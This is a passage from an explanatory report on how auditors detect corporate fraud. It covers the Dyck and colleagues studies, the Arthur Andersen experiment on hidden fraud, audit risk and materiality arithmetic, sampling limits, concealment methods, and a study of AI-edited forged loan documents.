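| Someone else outside management exposed it | 136 | 15% |
| The company disclosed it | 64 | 14% |
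| All large listed companies, per year | 20,171 company-years | 5% |

In the great majority of auditor changes at companies with frauds, the company had ended the relationship. This suggests that companies punish auditors for exposing fraud, but it is less certain which came first. A company may already have been in conflict with its auditor, and if it fired the auditor before the fraud came out, the dismissal could have helped to expose the fraud. The 50 percent also represents only 8 of 16 companies.

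Losing one client might be worthwhile for an auditor if a reputation for honesty attracted others. The study tested this using 290 large companies that chose a new auditor in 1999 and 2000. Accounting firms whose existing clients had been involved in more frauds were less likely to win the new business. The study also covered more than 350 companies that had to replace Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, when Andersen collapsed in 2002. Among these companies, accounting firms that had exposed frauds themselves were slightly more likely to be chosen, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

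When a fraud becomes public, it harms the auditor's reputation, and the auditor gains no clear benefit from revealing it. The partner in charge of the audit can face even stronger pressure not to reveal it. Dyck and colleagues report that Arthur Andersen promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended for improper conduct in the audit of Waste Management, a refuse company.

### A larger share after the 2002 reforms

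Auditors did better, however, on frauds that ended after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. They exposed 9 of these 38 frauds, or 24 percent, more than any other group, compared with 7 of the 114 that ended before the act, or 6 percent. The SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. The employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent, although the law gave whistleblowers new protection against dismissal.

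The auditors' share rose mostly because they found more frauds per year, and partly because everyone else found fewer. The earlier period covers about six and a half years and the later one about two and a half. Auditors went from roughly one fraud a year to nearly four, while everyone else together went from about 16 a year to about 12. If the others had kept up their earlier pace, the auditors' share would have been about 18 percent instead of 24.

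The increase is too large to dismiss as luck, but its size is uncertain because there are so few cases. The auditors' share was plausibly between 3 and 12 percent before the reforms and between 13 and 39 percent after them. Coding two or three cases differently would noticeably change the later figure.

The cause is harder to establish, because so much changed within a few months. Sarbanes-Oxley stopped accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, and gave auditors a role in evaluating companies' controls. A new auditing standard on fraud followed in October 2002. Arthur Andersen had also just collapsed, so other firms knew that a scandal could destroy them. Dyck and colleagues say their data can't separate these influences.

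Some of the increase may also have been temporary. Hundreds of large companies took on a new auditor in 2002 after Arthur Andersen collapsed, and a new auditor has no earlier opinion to defend. Boards and investors were also unusually alert. The data covered too short a period after the reforms to show whether the change would last.

ACFE's surveys show no comparable jump. The share of frauds that external auditors exposed barely changed between the 2004 and 2006 editions. Those surveys mostly cover theft, so they don't contradict the result for large companies, but they suggest that any improvement was limited to the kinds of fraud that lead to shareholder lawsuits.

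### Evidence from later years

Later counts are scarce and hard to compare with the American one. *Who detects corporate fraud under the thriving of the new media?* (Sun, Sun and Wu, 2021) studied frauds at Chinese listed companies from 2006 to 2015. Of the outside market forces it examined, the media were the most important in exposing fraud. Analysts and short sellers rarely exposed fraud directly, but fraud was more likely to come to light at companies with unusual levels of short selling. This gives some support to Dyck and colleagues' decision to look for short sellers behind other people's revelations.

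The Chinese study supports the general finding that people without a formal duty to check the accounts play a large part in exposing fraud. It is weak evidence about American auditors, who work under different laws and alongside a different press.

*The roles and interplay of enforcers and auditors* (Campa, Quagli and Ramassa, 2023) reviewed 64 articles on auditors and regulators published in leading accounting journals between 2000 and 2020. Nearly all the articles used American data, but they measured fraud in many different ways, often by restatements or enforcement actions. Few described individual frauds in enough detail to show how both auditors and regulators had missed them.

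ACFE's 2026 edition includes recent cases, but so few of them involve false accounts that a lasting improvement at large listed companies could easily fail to show up in its figures. It is still unknown whether auditors kept the 24 percent share they reached after 2002.

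## How much corporate fraud is never found

Auditors' share of the exposed frauds gives their detection rate only when combined with an estimate of how much fraud stays hidden.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, made such an estimate for large American listed companies. They started from an identity:

share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud that comes to light ÷ chance that a fraud comes to light

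If 3 percent of companies are committing frauds that are later found, and each fraud has a one-in-three chance of being found, then 9 percent of companies are committing fraud. Researchers can get the 3 percent figure from lawsuits and regulators' files. To estimate the chance that a fraud is found, they need a group of companies where almost every fraud was found, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen provided one.

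### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. That October its client Enron acknowledged an SEC inquiry, and by late November the press was questioning Andersen's record at other companies too. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who feared inheriting a scandal, while journalists and short sellers looked for the next Enron. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so the clients had no reason to behave more honestly beforehand.

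The researchers used this sudden scrutiny as follows:

1. They took 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets.
2. They counted frauds that began before November 30, 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They left out later frauds because the scandal may have changed how companies behaved.
3. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies.
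4. They assumed that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients.
5. They divided the exposure rate at the other companies by the rate at the former Andersen clients.

If both assumptions hold, the exposure rate at former Andersen clients is the true rate of fraud in both groups. The ratio is then the chance that normal scrutiny exposes a fraud.

The study did this for four measures of misconduct. For each measure, it gives the total number of cases and the ratio, which are enough to calculate the count for each of the two groups.

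| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-detected fraud | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud at large | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Restatements are corrections to accounts a company has already published, and the researchers excluded corrections of clerical errors. The SEC issues enforcement releases when it acts against a company, an executive or an auditor over accounting. Securities fraud at large means shareholder class actions, including some unrelated to false accounts. For example, shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's sued because it had not disclosed that its revenue depended on price fixing.

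Some of those class actions count as auditor-detected frauds. In some of these, the auditor exposed the fraud directly. In others, the auditor issued a qualified opinion (one with a stated reservation), and the company or an analyst then revealed the fraud. This count is broader than the one in the authors' earlier study of 216 cases, which credited only whoever exposed the fraud first.

### From one fraud in three to one company in ten

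For their best estimate, Dyck and colleagues pooled auditor-detected fraud with restatements, because a new auditor is more likely to find false accounts than price fixing. The pooled ratio is 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about two in three frauds are never found.

Restatements make up 168 of the 189 pooled cases, so the 0.33 ratio mostly reflects restatements. A company can restate its accounts without having meant to deceive anyone, and a new auditor may read the accounting rules more strictly than the old one did. The ratio for deliberate fraud could be different.

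In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives the study's main result, that about 10 percent were committing alleged securities fraud, with a confidence interval from 7 to 14 percent. Dividing by 0.47, the ratio for securities fraud itself, gives 7 percent. The authors prefer 10 percent because they think the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients missed many frauds outside the accounts, which would make 0.47 too high.

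The estimate has also changed over time. In a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that one quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud.

The published paper also estimates the cost to shareholders. Earlier research had put the loss at 25 percent of a company's share value when fraud is exposed and about 11 percent when it stays hidden. Hidden fraud still lowers a company's value because cover-ups are expensive and employees or customers may notice that something is wrong. Weighting these losses by the one third of frauds that are exposed and the two thirds that stay hidden gives an average of 16 percent. With 10 percent of companies committing fraud, the yearly cost is 1.6 percent of the value of all listed companies, or $830 billion in 2021. The figure for hidden fraud is the least certain part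 of the estimate, because it comes from the share returns of companies whose accounts only looked suspicious.

### Why the chance of detection may be lower, or higher

The two assumptions affect the result in different ways. Without them, the identity gives:

chance that a fraud comes to light = ratio × fraction of frauds exposed at former Andersen clients × (fraud rate at Andersen clients ÷ fraud rate elsewhere)

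The paper sets the last two terms to 1. The fraction exposed can't be more than 1 and was probably less, since even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. If it was 0.8, the chance of detection falls from 0.33 to 0.27. Enron also made auditors and regulators more alert at every other company, so the chance of detection in a quieter period was probably lower still. The paper therefore calls its ratios upper bounds on detection and its estimates of hidden fraud lower bounds.

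The last term could instead raise the result. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud 1.5 times as often as other companies, the chance of detection would be 0.5 instead of 0.33. The ratios are upper bounds only if Andersen's clients committed fraud no more often than other companies.

To test this, the authors compared 483 Andersen clients with 1,792 other large companies from 1998 to 2000. They applied two formulas that other researchers had developed to detect manipulated accounts from patterns in the figures. The first flagged 32 percent of Andersen's clients and 41 percent of the others, and the second flagged 59 percent and 62 percent. A formula that flags more than half of all companies is imprecise, but neither set of results suggests that Andersen's clients were more likely to have manipulated their accounts.

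Andersen's clients and the other companies also had similar rates of exposed misconduct. Auditors had detected fraud at 1.9 percent of Andersen's clients and 2.0 percent of the others. Restatements were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16 percent compared with 14 percent, but chance could explain that gap. Adjusting for size, debt, profitability and industry did not reveal a difference.

The counts of exposed misconduct are a weaker test than they seem. If Andersen let through frauds that nobody else noticed either, its clients would have had more hidden fraud, which the counts would not include. The formulas partly avoid this problem because they use the accounts themselves.

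Other research on Andersen is mixed. Kumar and Lim (2015), in *Was Andersen's audit quality lower than its peers?*, used five measures of audit quality and found no material difference overall in the five years before the collapse. But in 2000 Andersen was less likely than its rivals to warn that a client might go out of business, which they took as a sign of weakened independence. *Comparing the Auditor Quality of Arthur Andersen* measured quality by legal actions against the big accounting firms over three three-year periods from 1996 to 2004. Andersen matched its rivals in the first period and did worse in the next two. The last period followed Enron, when Andersen was an obvious target for lawsuits, but the middle one covers most of the years relevant here.

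There were also doubts about the office that audited Enron. *Did Houston Clients of Arthur Andersen Recognize Publicly Available Bad News* (Krishnan, 2005) found that, among Houston companies, Andersen's clients were slower to reflect bad news in their earnings. The Andersen experiment does not depend on that office, however. Without Texan companies, the ratio is 0.32 for restatements and 0.25 for auditor-detected fraud.

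### Later years, smaller companies and one industry

The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's former clients were more prone to fraud, the gap should have persisted. If the scrutiny had only brought discoveries forward, those companies should have had fewer discoveries later. The ratios were 0.98 for enforcement releases, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for securities fraud, and none was clearly different from 1.

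This is reassuring about restatements but less so about securities fraud, where the rate among former Andersen clients was still about 1.6 times that of other companies. The test also doesn't rule out that Andersen tolerated more fraud before 2001, because new auditors had already had two years to clean up the accounts.

Companies with less than $750 million in assets showed a similar pattern in the original period. The ratio was 0.42 for restatements and 0.29 for securities fraud. For enforcement releases it was 0.64, too close to 1 to be conclusive with 40 cases.

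The result for auditor-detected fraud is less robust. Andersen had unusually many clients in communications and transport. Without companies in those industries, the ratio doubled from 0.29 to 0.59 and was no longer clearly different from 1. The published figures imply that those industries accounted for 4 of the 7 cases at former Andersen clients but only 1 of the 14 cases elsewhere. The restatement ratio barely changed, rising to 0.36. The paper describes its results as substantially unchanged when particular industries are excluded, which is true of restatements but not of auditor-detected fraud.

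### What auditors found under suspicion

A ratio of 0.29 means that exposures linked to auditors were about three and a half times as frequent at former Andersen clients as elsewhere. Because this estimate is based on 21 cases, the true multiple could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 8.

One reading is that auditors can find far more fraud than they normally do. The new auditors seem to have worked harder. Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that they charged clients more the longer Andersen had audited them, perhaps because they expected more problems. About a quarter of the clients kept the same partner, who had moved to another firm, but someone new could still check the work. The head of Grant Thornton, one such firm, testified that other people there had reviewed the work on a client it took over from Andersen.

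The other possible explanation is that auditors had help. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, regulators, investors and the news media were all looking more closely at these companies. An auditor who qualified an opinion in 2002 may have been following up a newspaper report or a worried director's question.

The table allows a rough comparison of the two. Subtracting the auditor-detected cases from all securities fraud cases leaves 8 at former Andersen clients (2.3 percent) and 34 elsewhere (1.4 percent), so exposures without a link to auditors were only about 1.6 times as frequent under suspicion. Auditors' exposures rose more, which suggests that auditors did more than pass on other people's discoveries, but with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance.

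Even if the auditors were able to detect fraud, the experiment can't separate the effect of a fresh look from the effect of the fear of missing something, because most of these companies got a new audit team at the same time as they came under suspicion.

### A rough detection rate for auditors

The estimate of hidden fraud supplies the missing term in the formula for auditors' detection rate. In their earlier study, Dyck and colleagues found that auditors were first to expose about 10 percent of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves. If one fraud in three comes to light:

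detection rate ≈ 10% × 0.33 ≈ 3%

By this calculation, auditors are first to expose about one fraud in 30 at large listed companies. The two inputs come from different samples:

- The 10 percent leaves out frauds that companies disclosed themselves. Including them lowers the auditors' share to 7.4 percent and their detection rate to about 2.5 percent.
- The 0.33 comes mostly from restatements, while the 10 percent comes from class actions. Using the 0.47 for securities fraud with the 7.4 percent share gives about 3.5 percent.
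- The 10 percent covers 1996 to 2004, but the 0.33 describes only the two years after Enron.

Defining detection more broadly makes a larger difference. In the Andersen experiment, auditors helped expose fraud at 0.6 percent of the companies that had not been Andersen clients, counting cases where a qualified opinion led someone else to reveal the fraud. If the true fraud rate was the 4.2 percent found at former Andersen clients, auditors helped expose about 14 percent of all securities frauds. This calculation compares companies from the same years, but auditors were unusually alert then, and it is based on 14 cases in one group and 15 in the other.

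Neither figure includes misstatements that auditors make companies correct before publication.

### Asking executives, and modeling their choices

Another approach is to ask company executives, who would know. Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, recruited nearly a thousand of them from the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American listed companies. None of those asked directly admitted to accounting fraud at their company between 2018 and 2023.

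Other executives took part in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. According to Gies College of Business' *Gies researcher uses novel approach to uncover prevalence of earnings manipulation* (2025), one group received a list of harmless statements, such as "I have children", and reported how many were true. A second group did the same with a list that also included a statement about committing accounting fraud. If the first group averaged 2.00 true statements and the second averaged 2.12, about 12 percent of the second group must have counted the fraud statement. The actual estimate was 12.4 percent.

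This estimate covers any fraud within about five years, while the 10 percent from the Andersen experiment is for a single year. If each fraud lasted two years and no company committed more than one, about 3.5 percent of companies would have been committing fraud at any given time. The question was also narrower, covering only accounting fraud rather than every kind of securities fraud. Only 12.9 percent of the executives approached responded, and the estimate is imprecise because it comes from the difference between the averages of two small samples. Some guilty executives may have lied despite this protection, which would make the estimate too low.

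Models of managers' incentives imply that far more misreporting stays hidden. In *Consequences of Misreporting*, Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026) built a model in which managers inflate profits to raise money more cheaply and weigh that against the risk of detection. They chose the model's settings to match data on American companies from 2003 to 2019, including how often companies had to correct deliberate misstatements and how long the misstatements had lasted. In the best-fitting version, a misreporting company has a 2.1 percent chance of detection each year, and about 38 percent of companies are misreporting at any time.

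Over five years, a yearly chance of 2.1 percent adds up to about 10 percent. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) uses a different model of chief executives' choices and estimates a 14 percent chance over five years. Both are well below one in three. But these models include misstatements too small to lead to a lawsuit, and they infer hidden misreporting from what a calculating manager would do. If real managers are more honest than that, the models overstate how much misreporting stays hidden.

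The lowest estimate of how much fraud is caught comes from a study of regulatory penalties. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) used statistical models trained on past enforcement cases to estimate how many other companies were misrepresenting their finances. They estimated that 22.3 percent of companies do so in an average year and that regulators eventually penalize only 3.5 percent of those that start. The Andersen experiment's figure for enforcement releases was 52 percent, about 15 times as high. Part of the gap may arise because the experiment can count a fraud as hidden only if intense scrutiny would have led the SEC to act on it. The statistical models also count companies whose accounts resemble those of past offenders, some of which may have done nothing wrong.

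## What materiality and sampling leave unexamined

Auditors may miss fraud partly because they check so few of a company's records. The pump company might enter a million transactions in a year, while its auditor checks a few hundred of them. The auditor chooses what to test based on how likely each part of the accounts is to be wrong and how large a misstatement would have to be to matter.

### The audit risk model

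Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) describes three risks that contribute to it:

- Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. An estimate of future warranty claims is riskier in this sense than a fixed rent.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time.
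- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests miss it.

A common way to combine them is to multiply:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The first two risks belong to the company, so the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk depends on the auditor's own work. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent for the pump company's sales, sets inherent risk at 100 percent to be safe, and judges that the controls would stop half of all material misstatements:

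detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

The auditor's tests are therefore allowed to miss one material misstatement in ten. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, divides these tests into broad comparisons, such as this year's profit margin against last year's, and checks of individual items. If the comparisons would miss 30% of material misstatements, the item checks are allowed to miss 33%, because 30% × 33% is about 10%. An auditor who trusts the controls and the comparisons can test fewer items.

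An auditor can hold audit risk to 5 percent and still miss half of the material misstatements that occur. Audit risk is the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. With control risk at 50 percent, if the auditor puts inherent risk at 20 percent instead of 100, detection risk can rise to 50 percent and audit risk is still 5 percent. The overall risk looks low only because the auditor expects few misstatements.

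Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, which is reasonable for accidents. A bookkeeper who mistypes a figure does not pick an error that both the supervisor and the auditor will overlook. But someone committing fraud can plan around each check. Suppose the pump company's finance chief invents sales, overrides the controls, and keeps the totals close to what the auditor expects. The controls and the comparisons now miss the fraud for certain, and only the item checks are left:

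100% × 100% × 100% × 33% = 33%

The true risk is more than six times the 5 percent the auditor intended, even though the auditor applied the formula correctly. It is even higher if the finance chief has forged the documents supporting the sales.

The PCAOB presents the formula as a planning aid that leaves out some factors, and its standards require stronger tests where the auditor sees a higher risk. This requirement protects investors only if the auditor recognizes the risk. SEC accounting staff warn that auditors can focus on the risk of error and overlook the risk of fraud. People committing fraud can also learn from earlier audits which accounts get little attention, and use those accounts.

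### How an auditor sets the materiality figure

To plan the tests, the auditor defines "material" as a sum of money, usually a percentage of a benchmark such as profit. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 320 Materiality in planning and performing an audit*, an older standard from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives the examples of 5 percent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 percent of revenue or expenses for a nonprofit. If the pump company earns $80 million before tax, 5 percent is $4 million.

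Other benchmarks can give quite different materiality thresholds. The table applies the common ranges in CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities* to invented figures for the pump company.

| Benchmark | Pump company | Common range | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $800 million | 0.5–1% | $4–8 million |
| Total assets | $600 million | 1–2% | $6–12 million |
| Net assets (assets minus debts) | $300 million | 2–5% | $6–15 million |
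| Profit after tax | $60 million | 5–10% | $3–6 million |

The highest figure is five times the lowest. CPA Ireland advises using the lower percentages when risk is high, but the auditor chooses both the benchmark and the percentage.

American auditors rarely disclose their materiality thresholds to outsiders. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) could study these thresholds in *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments* because the eight largest accounting firms had given them to PCAOB inspectors. Across the 4,284 yearly audits in the sample, the thresholds varied widely around 5 percent of pre-tax income. Differences in income, revenue and assets explained about 90 percent of the variation in their dollar amounts, so auditors seemed to weigh several measures of company size.

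Audits with materiality thresholds near the top of the normal range took fewer hours and led to smaller proposed corrections. Companies with the loosest thresholds were more likely to restate their accounts later. This suggests that auditors using loose thresholds miss misstatements they would have caught with stricter ones, although companies with loose thresholds may differ in other ways. The sample also may not represent all audits, because the PCAOB picks audits to inspect partly for their risk.

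The auditor uses a figure lower than $4 million for each account, called performance materiality, because smaller errors can add up. If sales and inventory were each overstated by $2.5 million, each error would be under $4 million, but together they would make the financial statements materially wrong. According to Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, the most common level of performance materiality in UK audit reports is at least 75 percent of overall materiality, which would be at least $3 million here.

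The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is stricter. Its audit manual (GAO, 2026) generally sets materiality at 3 percent of the benchmark and performance materiality at one third of that. Using one third instead of three quarters would cut the pump company's performance materiality from $3 million to about $1.3 million.

Auditors also set an amount below which they do not list misstatements. GAO generally puts it at no more than 5 percent of performance materiality. For the pump company, with performance materiality of $3 million, that is at most $150,000, which is more than the median loss of $104,000 in ACFE's 2026 cases. Under GAO's stricter performance materiality, the amount would be at most about $67,000, so a $104,000 misstatement would be listed.

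The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) discusses a company that overstates its profit by 4 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. It accepts a percentage as a first step but not as the whole test, because a smaller misstatement may still matter if it raises managers' bonuses or keeps the company within the terms of a loan. It also warns about managers who overstate profit by slightly less than the threshold.

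These rules help only after the auditor has found something. The sample size still depends mainly on the dollar threshold, because the auditor can't consider the motive behind a false invoice nobody has examined. An auditor may set a lower threshold for a sensitive account, but has to know in advance which accounts are sensitive.

### Choosing which dollars to check

Suppose customers owe the pump company $100 million at the end of the year, spread over thousands of unpaid invoices. The auditor will tolerate a misstatement of up to $3 million in this balance. The PCAOB suggests examining every item that could exceed the tolerable amount by itself, so the auditor would check any invoice of $3 million or more. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume no invoice is that large.

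For the rest, the auditor can use monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar an equal chance of selection. The auditor lists the invoices, numbers their dollars from 1 to 100 million, and uses a computer to draw some at random. The auditor then checks in full each invoice that contains a drawn dollar. An invoice for $50,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be checked as one for $5,000.

The auditor calculates the sample size as follows:

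sample size = confidence factor × balance ÷ tolerable misstatement

= 3 × $100 million ÷ $3 million = 100

A confidence factor of 3 gives about 95 percent confidence if the auditor expects to find no errors. The chance of selecting at least one false dollar is:

1 − (1 − false dollars ÷ balance)^sample size

If $3 million of the balance is false, each draw has a 97 percent chance of landing on a genuine dollar. The chance that all 100 draws land on genuine dollars is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent, so the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one false dollar. The same factor of 3 fits an example in the PCAOB's standard, where finding no failed controls in 60 items is enough to conclude that the failure rate is probably below 5 percent, since 60 × 5% = 3.

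The auditor might use a much smaller sample after deciding to rely on controls and comparisons. If the auditor accepts a 33 percent chance that the item checks will miss a material misstatement, as in the earlier example, the confidence factor falls to about 1.1 and the sample to 37 items. The table shows the chance of selecting at least one false dollar for each sample size.

| False amount in the $100 million | 100 items | 37 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
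|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000,000 | 95% | 68% | about 100 |
| $500,000 | 39% | 17% | about 600 |
| $104,000 | 10% | 4% | about 2,900 |

For a material fraud, a sample of 100 items has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false invoice, and doubling the sample to 200 would raise that chance to 99.8 percent. If auditors test all 100 items and still miss frauds of this size, more likely reasons than sample size are that the false items looked genuine, the auditor misjudged them, or the fraud lay outside the balance the auditor sampled.

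An auditor's sample is likely to miss a smaller theft. Suppose a clerk pockets $104,000 that customers have paid and leaves their invoices marked as unpaid. The auditor has a 90 percent chance of selecting none of those invoices. To have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one, the auditor would need to check about 2,900 items in this balance alone, and the theft would be too small to change an investor's view of the company.

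Repeated audits help only a little. If the clerk steals the same amount every year and clears away the old invoices, each audit gives the auditor another 10 percent chance of sampling a false invoice. After four audits, the chance of having sampled at least one is only about 34 percent.

Auditors often need larger samples than this example suggests, because it assumes that the auditor expects no errors, and most large ledgers contain some honest mistakes. HighBond's *Calculating sample size for a monetary unit sample*, part of a manual for audit software, gives an example with the same 3 percent threshold but expected errors of 1 percent, which requires a sample of 219 items. GAO's stricter performance materiality would also raise the pump company's sample, from 100 to 225. The number of invoices, however, has almost no effect on the sample size unless it is very small.

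An auditor who does select a false invoice still has to decide what it implies about the rest of the balance. The usual method is to scale up the misstatement found in the sample. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000 estimates an overstatement of $60,000 in the whole group. This makes sense for mistakes that occur at a steady rate, but a single forged invoice may belong to a scheme of any size, possibly in several accounts, so fraud ordinarily requires broader consideration than error under the PCAOB's standard.

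### Transactions and agreements outside the sample

The calculation applies only to dollars that are in the ledger and in an account the auditor chose to sample, so it doesn't cover several kinds of fraud.

A sample of recorded transactions cannot include one that the company never recorded. Auditors look for omissions by starting from a different record. GAO suggests tracing entries in a shipping log to recorded sales, and tracing payments made after year-end to debts that the company should already have recorded. This works only if the other record is complete. If the chief executive signs a secret loan agreement and repayments begin after the audit ends, neither the ledger nor the payments that auditors check will reveal the loan.

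**Accounts that the auditor considers low-risk.** If the auditor believes that controls would miss 10 percent of material misstatements and comparisons would miss 30 percent, the combined risk is 3 percent, already below the 5 percent target. The PCAOB notes that checks of individual items may then be unnecessary. Without those checks, the auditor cannot select a false invoice, however large the fraud. A manager who has kept an account from drawing attention for years may lead the auditor to skip the checks without altering any document the auditor reads.

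The pump company ships $2 million of pumps to a distributor in December and records a sale. In a separate letter, known as a side agreement, the sales director promises that the distributor may return the pumps and need not pay until it has resold them, so the company probably should not have recorded the sale yet. An auditor who selects the invoice will find that the order, shipping papers and customer are all real, because the problem appears only in the letter.

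A bribe can be recorded as an ordinary cost. Suppose a company pays an agent $80,000 for "market research", and the agent passes half of it to an official who awards a contract. The invoice matches the payment, a manager has approved it, and the total for expenses is correct. An auditor who selects this item could ask to see the research, but checking only the amount would not reveal the bribe. The sum is far below the materiality threshold, although the SEC bulletin says a small misstatement may be material if it hides an unlawful transaction.

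Auditors can reduce these gaps by choosing some items deliberately. GAO recommends this for items that look unusual, involve high-risk customers, or fall just before or after year-end. An auditor who reads every large December contract is more likely to notice odd terms than one who relies on a random sample. But the results apply only to the chosen items, so the auditor needs other evidence about the rest.

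### Software that tests every entry

Software can now read a company's whole ledger, match each sale to an order, a shipping record and a payment, and flag duplicates, round amounts or entries by people who do not normally make them. This removes the sampling problem for any fraud that leaves a recognizable pattern. For example, a duplicate payment of $104,000 has a 10 percent chance of entering a sample of 100 from a $100 million account, but a program that compares all payments should find it.

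In 2026 this software supplements sampling more than it replaces it. Figures on how many audits test whole ledgers are scarce, but sampling is still central to the rules. GAO's June 2026 manual requires sampling when auditors can't efficiently get enough assurance from items they choose themselves. The PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis. According to Fieldguide, the changes clarify what evidence an auditor gets from testing a whole population. In the UK, the FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) reviewed how audit firms approve such tools and monitor their use.

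Auditors still use samples partly because comparing an entry with the company's other records doesn't check it against the outside world. A program can make a million such comparisons in minutes, but someone still has to call a customer or inspect a warehouse. Fieldguide adds that only a proper sample lets an auditor draw a conclusion about items nobody has examined.

False alarms are another reason. Suppose 50 of the pump company's million entries are fraudulent, and the software flags 90 percent of them along with 1 percent of the honest ones. The auditor gets a list of about 10,045 entries, of which 45, or one in 223, are fraudulent. If the auditor has time to investigate only 100 of them, chosen at random, there is about a 36 percent chance that at least one is fraudulent. Without the software, the chance for 100 random entries would be only 0.5 percent. The software makes the search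 far more effective, but the auditor is again checking only a sample, this time of the flagged entries.

Testing every transaction also doesn't help if the test checks for the wrong thing. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. If the finance chief has created an order, a shipping record and a payment for each invented sale, the program will find that they all agree. It will also pass the agent's $80,000 invoice if the payment matches, and it can't flag the secret loan or the distributor's letter unless they appear in its data.

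## How fraud is built to pass the audit

Most people who commit fraud against their employer try to hide it. In ACFE's 2026 survey, only 11 percent of cases involved no concealment. Examiners could name several concealment methods for one case, so the shares below overlap.

| Concealment method | Share of cases, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Made false paper documents | 39% |
| Changed existing paper documents | 33% |
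| Made false electronic files | 28% |
| Changed existing electronic files | 28% |
| Destroyed or held back paper documents | 19% |
| Entered false transactions in the accounts | 19% |
| Deleted or held back electronic files | 17% |
| Changed transactions already in the accounts | 14% |
| None | 11% |
| Made false journal entries (direct adjustments to the ledger) | 9% |
| Manipulated account reconciliations | 7% |

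Perpetrators forged documents more often than they tampered with the ledger, because a forged document can make tampering unnecessary. For example, a purchasing clerk who invents a consulting firm only needs to forge an invoice from it. The accounts department records and pays the invoice in good faith, so the ledger and the document agree.

These figures may leave out the most convincing forgeries, since nobody has discovered them. Many perpetrators probably forged documents to satisfy a supervisor, and an auditor may never have looked at those documents.

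### Forged documents and the size of the sample

In the earlier sampling example, an auditor who tests 100 items from a $100 million balance has a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one false invoice if $3 million is false. The auditor still has to recognize it. Suppose that each forged invoice passes inspection 90 percent of the time:

chance that one draw exposes the fraud = 3% × 10% = 0.3%

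chance that 100 draws expose it = 1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 26%

| How often a forgery passes inspection | Chance of finding the fraud with 100 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | about 100 |
| 50% | 78% | about 200 |
| 90% | 26% | about 1,000 |
| 99% | 3% | about 10,000 |

If forged papers pass the auditor's checks 90 percent of the time, a $3 million fraud that uses them is as hard to find as a $300,000 fraud that doesn't.

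This calculation assumes that each forged invoice gives the auditor an independent chance to notice the fraud. But if all the forgeries come from one template, an auditor who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. In the extreme case, the auditor recognizes either all of them as forgeries or none. The chance of finding the fraud is then 95% × 10%, or about 10 percent, and a larger sample barely raises it.

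### Documents edited or made with AI

The 90 percent is only an assumption, but an experiment with loan files came close to it. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to edit the PDFs of 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips, tax forms and similar papers. The agents replaced the holder's name, address and account numbers, producing 134 forgeries that kept the issuers' fonts and layout. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing reviewed the files without knowing that anyone had altered them. They raised a concern that traced back to an edit in 14 of their 132 judgments (10.6 percent).

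All 14 concerns came from numbers that did not match, such as two versions of an account number. The editing process had left these mismatches behind, and the researchers knowingly kept them. The reviewers caught mismatches within a single file in 9 of 23 judgments, and those visible only by comparing files in 5 of 78. They found nothing in the 31 files without a mismatch. Some of their concerns were about appearance, such as transactions that looked cropped, but the genuine statements looked the same.

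The 10.6 percent is at best a rough guide to what an auditor would catch. Only three people took part, each paid $25 or $30 to review more than 40 files, and the researchers work for a company that develops forgery detection. They also left every amount and date unchanged. Someone who wants to deceive an auditor usually has to change the amounts, which creates more chances for the figures to be inconsistent.

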